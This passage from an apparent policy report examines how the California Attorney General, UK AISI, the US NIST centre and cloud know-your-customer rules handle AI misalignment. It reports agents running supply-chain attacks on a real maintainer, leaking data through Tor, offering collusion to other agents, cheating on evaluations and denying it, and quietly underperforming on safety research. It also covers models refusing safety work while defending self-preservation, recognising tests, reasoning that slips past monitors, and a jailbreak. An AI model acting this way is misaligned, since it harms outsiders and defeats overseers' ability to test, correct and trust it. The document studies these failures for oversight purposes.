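Publicity prompts these institutions to act. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. He had the same powers in May, but nobody outside the company knew about the message board then.

The investigators can subpoena almost anything, including training records, internal emails and test logs. But Bonta says that OpenAI has answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The researchers whom OpenAI invited in had transcripts of the attack within weeks. A court can enforce a subpoena, but evidence comes much faster when a company cooperates willingly.

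The staff are mostly lawyers and consumer investigators. They are good at comparing a company's promises with its conduct, which is most of what the deception claim requires. They are less able to tell whether a falsified log is a quirk of one test or a sign of a general tendency. They can hire experts, but OpenAI will hire its own, and a judge without technical training may have to choose between them.

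Their powers to compel are the broadest of any institution that has dealt with the July attack. They can obtain testimony under oath, and a court can take a company's profits or order it to change how it trains and tests models. A case may take many years, as the lead paint case did. It began in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. A judge can grant a temporary injunction much sooner, but the state would first have to show that it is likely to win.

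Attorneys general and the FTC are rewarded for judgments, settlements and visible protection of the public. They have nothing to sue over when an agent deceives its developer in a sealed test and its behavior contradicts no public promise. When they do have a case, both sides often benefit from settling, and the evidence may stay confidential. Bonta's suit could produce the first full account of the 80 incidents, but only if OpenAI has to hand over the records and the court lets the public read them.

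## The UK AI Security Institute: from misuse tests to misalignment tests

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can learn a lot from a model's logs, but they see only what developers agree to share. A state attorney general, by contrast, can go to court for a developer's records but then has to hire someone to explain them. AISI began mostly with misuse tests, and ministers chose its name to emphasise national security and crime, but by late 2026 it was publishing unusually detailed tests for misalignment.

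### From Safety to Security

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first publicly backed body of its kind. A year later, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

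Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new name to the chair of the House of Commons science committee by listing misuses: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). UKAuthority quotes a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who thought the government was pivoting from safety to national security. Ian Hogarth, the renamed institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

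Ministers had not abandoned misalignment, however. In a statement to Parliament dated the same day as Kyle's letter, the government warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). It explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech, but not misalignment. Misalignment also fitted the new name, because an agent that breaks into a network is a security problem whether or not anyone told it to. Supporters of narrow mandates for AI bodies and supporters of broad ones can both cite this history.

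The misalignment work grew after the change. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its backers included Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. That November the institute published early results on whether models would sabotage safety research. In July 2026 it described how its staff look for ways to evade the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

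### How a misuse test runs

To test a model's cybersecurity capabilities, AISI's staff build a "cyber range", a simulated network containing a protected piece of data. They run the model as an agent on an isolated machine, tell it which networks it may attack, and let it work on its own for many steps.

Staff also switch off the developer's filters against hacking, and they allow internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, as UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains. Then they repeat the task and count how often the agent gets the data. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

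If a model gets through the whole network once, it has the ability to do so, and a patient criminal could presumably get the same result. It hardly matters whether the model guessed that the network was fake, because the attack took the same skill either way. The exception is a model that fails on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when testers told it to.

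These misuse tests have also produced evidence of misalignment, mostly by accident. On July 21, 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models in that study cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

A week later the institute discovered the 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its July cyber test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer in a supply-chain attack, which works through software that other people rely on. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

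The test's design contributed to this. The instructions named several forbidden systems but, as OpenAI points out, did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

Open internet access and disabled filters make sense when testing how a criminal could use a model, but they are much more dangerous if the model chooses its own targets. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. This is a small example of mission lock-in, since staff kept a set-up designed for misuse after the models had become too capable for it.

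### How a propensity test differs

The propensity tests in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* have the model work as a research assistant inside an AI company, with no instruction to misbehave. For example, it might have to write training data that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the test measures whether it quietly writes bad data instead.

AISI's staff choose four settings for each scenario: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research threatens to replace the tested model, and whether a person is supervising. They give a description of the scenario to a second AI model, which plays the user and makes up the result of every command the tested model runs. If the tested model refuses or remarks that it seems to be in a test, the second model can rewind the conversation and try another approach. An AI grader then flags possible sabotage in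 the transcripts, and staff read a sample of the flagged ones.

They also check whether the simulation is convincing. Staff mixed records of their own everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with simulated versions of the same jobs. The best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as simulated, mainly because the work in them was so sensitive.

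### What 300 clean runs prove

A single bad run proves that a model sometimes misbehaves. Good runs are weaker evidence, because the next one might be bad.

If a model attacks an outsider with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs contain no attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

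*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports a propensity test that Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran on eight models after the July incident. They simulated 100 hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. The upper bound on its rate is therefore 3/300, or 1%, because a model that tried in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of never trying in 300.

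Even 1% is a little optimistic, because the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times, and repetitions of one scenario probably resemble each other. If all three runs always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent observations and the bound would be 3%.

Serious misbehaviour in ordinary work can be much rarer than that. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged 34 responses as things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. At that rate, a tester doing 300 runs would see no such responses about 83% of the time, and would need nearly 5,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

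### When the model recognises the test

The 3/*n* bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of the 300 runs show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound for those situations rises from 1% to 10%. In general, if the model recognises a share *r* of the tests, the bound is 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If it recognises all of them, no number of runs gives a bound.

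Nobody knows how to measure *r* properly. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often but suspected a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested Astra for OpenAI and found that it showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo likewise concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

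A model can also look worse than it is if it attacks because it recognises that nothing in the simulation is real. In the simulated hacking challenges, Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs. But in July, Mythos 5 wrongly made the same kind of claim about a real software maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible for a safety test, but it makes the attack rates poor predictors of behaviour in real use.

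### Tests for research sabotage

The first case study covered three Anthropic models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) and OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not GPT-5's. The AI grader flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged transcript that staff reviewed was a false alarm.

More surprisingly, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, sometimes arguing that a model's instinct for self-preservation was valid. Both also refused a real request from an AISI researcher to help alter transcripts so that models would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 complied after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but Opus 4.5 still refused. Open refusal is much safer than hidden sabotage, but it is inconvenient for an institute that uses these models to build its tests.

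By April 2026 the institute had 297 scenarios and a second kind of test, described in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Staff gave the model a work history in which an AI had already begun to sabotage a project, then watched whether the model corrected the problem or carried on. None of the four Anthropic models started sabotage unprompted. Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview carried on from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

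A model in real use would rarely take over a half-finished plot, so the 7% does not estimate everyday behaviour. The concealment is more worrying because it would make a rare case hard to catch. All four models could also reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

AISI found no unprompted research sabotage in Astra either. Two months after Astra's release, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had been underperforming on OpenAI's own safety research and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. Astra may have underperformed because it was overcautious about writing attack code, not because it was hostile to the research. But quietly doing poor safety research is close to the behavior AISI had tested for and not found.

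### Tests for attacks on outsiders

The eight-model test of supply-chain attacks gave much less reassuring results.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
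| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 has the best measured record, with no attacks in 500 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its attack rate. But its reasoning suggests that it stopped mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if it became more skilled. Opus 5.5 has a higher upper bound but gave more reassuring reasons for stopping, although it may have given them because it suspected a test. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

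Järviniemi and colleagues also re-examined the July attack to find out why Mythos 5 had treated a real person as a character in an exercise. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into notes. The researchers took the notes from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

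With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's justifications were often poor. It treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. In some answers it even cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments they collected favoured continuing the attack, so the researchers suspect a kind of motivated reasoning. This could weaken oversight because many monitors read a model's reasoning, which may contain nothing suspicious if the model has convinced itself that the attack is harmless.

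Astra attacked less often when its instructions set clearer limits. In AISI's tests before release, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later round of tests, in which Astra's attack rate was 29.2%, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, clearer limits again reduced attacks, from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its judgment as approval.

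OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and when it replayed coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Those tasks were ordinary office programming, while the less flattering result came from a nearly hopeless hacking challenge, so both results can be true. A single "alignment" score would have hidden this difference. The public learned of the hacking result because a body outside OpenAI ran that test.

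### What carried over and what did not

AISI had arranged access to models before their release so it could test them for misuse, and it used the same access to test Astra and several Claude models for misalignment. Its access has also grown since its first case study, when it could not read GPT-5's reasoning. A year later it could read the reasoning of all eight models, including three from OpenAI.

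The institute also reused its software and staff from misuse testing for the misalignment tests. It already had people who knew how to run agents through long tasks and read the results. For the simulations, they adapted Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic's researchers had helped to build. Few other governments could have done this so quickly, and even the American testing centre has much less money.

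The secure facilities were only partly ready. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and rebuilt its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

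The trust AISI built through misuse testing may have been the most valuable thing it brought to misalignment testing. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each could read the unredacted transcripts, and the researchers compared findings as they worked. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. By contrast, Attorney General Bonta was still complaining in November about redacted messages from OpenAI.

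The access used for misuse tests did not extend to information about training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded it for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they could not check this without information that only Anthropic has. Anyone trying to correct a misaligned model needs to know how it became dangerous, which misuse testers seldom need to know.

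The institute also cannot search through a company's internal use of its models. After discovering incidents of its own, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. It found nothing else as serious as the four cases it already knew about. AISI's work on company monitors gives it a partial view of internal use, but testing a monitor doesn't involve reading the records of what the models did.

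AISI also lacks a reliable way to find hidden aims. In a post on its first case study, it warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success. A test that gives the model a hundred chances to misbehave would miss this if the model expected to get caught every time. Looking inside the model for signs of deception may eventually help, which is one reason for the institute to fund alignment research as well as run tests.

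### Can one test serve both purposes?

OpenAI treats a dangerous capability as a reason for safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It applied this reasoning to Astra after finding that the model could break into well-protected systems. On this view, AISI's original tests were always about misalignment as well as misuse. The eight-model test supports this to some extent, since practical barriers were the main thing stopping some of the models.

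The argument works best for weak models. Astra and Opus 5.5 are both highly capable, but one attacked in about a third of runs and the other in none.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a broader reply that also applies to propensity tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The paper concludes that pre-release testing is necessary but cannot be the "center of gravity for control", and it calls for greater reliance on staged release and live monitoring. Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research supports this, since it was discovered after the tests were over.

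This suggests that a government with only a testing institute would miss much of what it needs to know. But AISI's tests are still useful, because a simulated supply-chain attack harms nobody, while monitoring in use finds problems after the model has had a chance to do damage.

### The five questions at the institute

A new model is usually enough reason for AISI to start work, even if nobody has been hurt. None of the institutions that dealt with the Hugging Face attack can start so early. AISI can also investigate its own accidents. After its July accident, it ran separate investigations into security and alignment. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

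The institute can examine unreleased models, but mainly in situations its own staff have built. It sees little of what happens during training or in a company's daily work. OpenAI's agents, for example, were misbehaving during training in May.

The institute's staff are better placed to judge misalignment than those of any body in California or Brussels, but they rely heavily on AI. In the eight-model test, Opus 5 simulated the outside world and classified the results, including those from its own test. Human reviewers caught the grader's false alarms in the first case study, but sabotage that the grader missed would have been much harder to find.

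The institute is part of a government department and has almost no power to compel companies. No British law entitles it to demand a model, see training records or stop a release. OpenAI included the institute's findings about simulated attacks in the document that accompanied Astra's launch, but still released the model, with extra monitoring. A company that disliked the institute's results could stop cooperating, though so far the institute has kept its access after publishing embarrassing figures about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

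AISI is rewarded for discoveries, so it has reason to investigate a model's falsified log or strange excuse even if no harm follows. Its official mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, which suits the study of misalignment. The government's interest in the AI companies themselves creates pressure against this work. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow.

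## The US testing centre at NIST: mandate, money and authority

Britain's institute has a smaller American counterpart inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. The centre has had three names in three years. Its current mission is to test AI models for national security risks and to help the United States dominate international AI standards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The centre's staff seem to have tested the technology days earlier, but they apparently had little influence on the decision.

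### Three names

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, it began with a budget of $10 million and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute spent much of its early effort on misuse. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. One of the taskforce's aims was to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects it would cover, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional weapons. The list is open-ended but does not mention loss of control.

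In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission statement, reproduced by the research group SSTI, made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was mostly right about the centre's work. It stayed in NIST and kept testing new models, and by May 2026 its taskforce included more than ten agencies.

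CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. The centre's mission statement changed little apart from the terminology.

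According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's evaluations should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for misalignment, and after the summer of 2026, agents that break into other companies' servers are clearly a demonstrable risk. But a model's strange excuse in a laboratory log suggests a tendency without demonstrating a danger, so a cautious manager could reasonably decide that it falls outside the mission.

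The centre must also look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems, but its mission statement requires this only for systems from adversary countries. Finding hidden bad behaviour takes many of the same skills whether the model is Chinese or American, and whether a foreign engineer put the behaviour there or it emerged in training.

### Money and people

The centre has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a government technology loan, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute, AISI, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, their safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported some in confidence, but outsiders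 cannot tell.

The centre has few staff, but they have a good reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Political support has been weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, reportedly in part because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

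### What the centre publishes

The centre's recent publications give some evidence of mission lock-in. NIST is collecting comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system helps a person do something, such as make a weapon. Uplift is a question about misuse. The centre has also assessed Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The centre's work on Chinese models has other possible explanations besides lock-in. Their developers publish the weights, so the centre can download and test the models without anyone's permission, and a poor result does not embarrass an American company. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. NIST has since published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, so the ban either ended or did not apply to Chinese models.

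The best evidence against lock-in is an AI tool the centre built to search the records of its past tests for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) described the tool seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent might cheat by finding the answer to a task somewhere it should not have looked, or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software.

| Test | What the agents did | Minimum share of logs with a success due to cheating |
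|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Switched off checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

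OpenAI's agents were also trying to cheat on a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The rates in the table are low, but they include only successful cheating that the centre detected.

Hamin and Edelman treat cheating mainly as a measurement problem. If agents can raise their scores without getting better at the task, the scores will mislead anyone deciding whether to use those agents. Accurate measurement is a natural concern for a standards body, and it led the centre to study a form of misalignment without a change to its mission.

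The focus on measurement also affects the remedies. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to state the rules clearly and close loopholes. Clear rules also help in studying misalignment, because an agent that cheats after reading them is harder to excuse. But if evaluators close every loophole, they can't see what an agent does when it finds one. A team studying misalignment would leave some open on purpose, in an environment where the agent could do no damage.

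In October 2026 the centre co-wrote the federal guidance on control incidents, which deals directly with agents that act without instructions. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to work with independent auditors. The centre could hardly do the auditing itself with funding of $15 million a year. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms.

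Outside researchers have encouraged this shift. When NIST asked for comments on making AI agents secure, Apollo Research recommended faster work on tests for misalignment, including scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it.

### The June withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

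The government was worried about misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same. It has an interest in saying so, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick said he feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

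The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule against diverting goods to foreign military intelligence, and applied it to every foreign person worldwide. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

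On June 26 the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he described it in terms of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

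The centre's contribution is harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler answered that assessment was the centre's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer reports that the centre's test results had little influence on a decision that White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

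These accounts are compatible, because Kessler did not say the centre had recommended the letter. Anthropic also says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the centre's findings were a poor basis for forcing the model off the market.

Export controls would be a clumsy response to misalignment. They stopped everyone from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them might have kept serving Americans, and the letter did not prevent American staff from running the models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later were part of an internal test, so requiring a licence for foreign users would not have stopped them.

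### The voluntary framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

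The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices the designers must consult. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role anyway, but the order does not guarantee it one.

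The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, Britain's AISI could lose its early access to American models, and the public could lose its best source of independent misalignment tests.

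It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and an analysis on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create such a system. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. Three weeks after the order, and two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

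The framework has two gaps when applied to misalignment. First, the threshold depends on how well a model can hack, so a model that is very good at deception but only average at hacking could fall outside it. Second, the access period counts back from a planned release. The main model in the July attack was a research model without a release date, so OpenAI would have had no deadline for showing it to the government. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but doesn't have to.

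### If the centre found strong evidence

Suppose the centre tests an unreleased model and finds that it falsifies its logs in one run in ten, and more often when it believes nobody will read them. The staff would presumably tell the developer, which could retrain the model, delay it or carry on as planned. They could also tell the Commerce Secretary or their taskforce contacts at the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy. Another option since October is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

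None of these people would have to act, because, as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The existing powers also fit this finding badly. CISA can warn the owners of vulnerable networks, but the model has not threatened any particular network. The NSA can measure how well the model hacks, but the finding is not about hacking ability. The Justice Department has orders to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody has used this model to do that. The Commerce Department could send another export-control letter, but it would have to explain how falsified logs relate to foreign military intelligence.

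The government has known about this gap for some time. In July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, called for comprehensive emergency plans. The same month, the administration's AI Action Plan gave NIST the task of adding AI to existing incident-response frameworks. Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's reason, which was to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". In November 2026 NIST still listed the division of responsibilities among developers and users as future work.

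Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from companies have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and "well-defined government response capabilities". The response capabilities would help most in the case of the falsified logs, because the centre would already have the evidence and would need someone with a duty to respond to it.

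### The case for a light voluntary body

The main argument for leaving the centre without powers is that it depends on companies for almost all the information it needs. A developer has more reason to show an unfinished model to a friendly laboratory that cannot punish it than to a regulator. The centre has kept its relationships with the major developers through two administrations and three names. In June, Anthropic promised the centre and other agencies earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

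Anthropic published those promises on the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, so they may also be evidence that pressure works. Anthropic agreed to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and "misuse patterns", but it did not make the same promise about its models misbehaving on their own.

The argument for a light body would be stronger if the centre were further from the officials who can punish companies. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which is separate from the agency that licenses them. The centre, however, is in the same department as the export-control bureau and answers to the same Secretary. Kessler has told Congress that the bureau looks to the centre for assessments, so a developer could reasonably worry that a bad test result might lead to another letter. The centre therefore has some of a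 regulator's disadvantages, even though it cannot compel companies to do anything.

AISI's record suggests that relying on voluntary access is not the centre's main weakness. AISI has no more legal power over developers than the centre does, but it has the money to run large tests and has been free to publish embarrassing results about OpenAI and Anthropic. The centre's work on misalignment would probably benefit more from a bigger budget and the freedom to publish than from a power to demand models, at least until someone in the US government has a duty to act on its findings.

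### The five questions at NIST

Like AISI, the centre acts in response to new models. It normally needs the developer to offer an American model for testing, but it can start testing a Chinese model with published weights the day the model is released. In both cases it can act before anyone has been hurt, which makes it better suited to misalignment than California's emergency office.

The centre can see what developers give it and what its own tests record. Its partners in the taskforce can add classified work on weapons and hacking. It has no right to see training, internal use or a company's incident records, where the first signs of the July attack appeared.

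The centre has few staff, but they can judge evidence of misalignment well. They spotted agents cheating in tests months before the problem became widely known, and they have a tool for finding more cases. They would struggle to examine an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack without outside help.

The centre cannot compel anyone to do anything. Its influence depends on whether the Commerce Secretary or the White House wants its advice, and in June they seem to have wanted little of it.

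The centre's incentives are its least favourable feature for work on misalignment. Its mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. Reporting a backdoor in a Chinese model serves those aims, but reporting that a leading American model deceives its developers could give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. The centre's staff have also already seen the White House remove a director in four days.

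## Cloud know-your-customer rules

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. More than two years earlier, it had proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out the computers used to train such models, to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do when someone opens an account. Officials designed the rule to catch foreign hackers, and its legal basis makes it hard to extend to American developers with misaligned models.

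### From banks to cloud companies

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how their duties have grown. Banks must now also identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, check risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Compliance was poor until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime.

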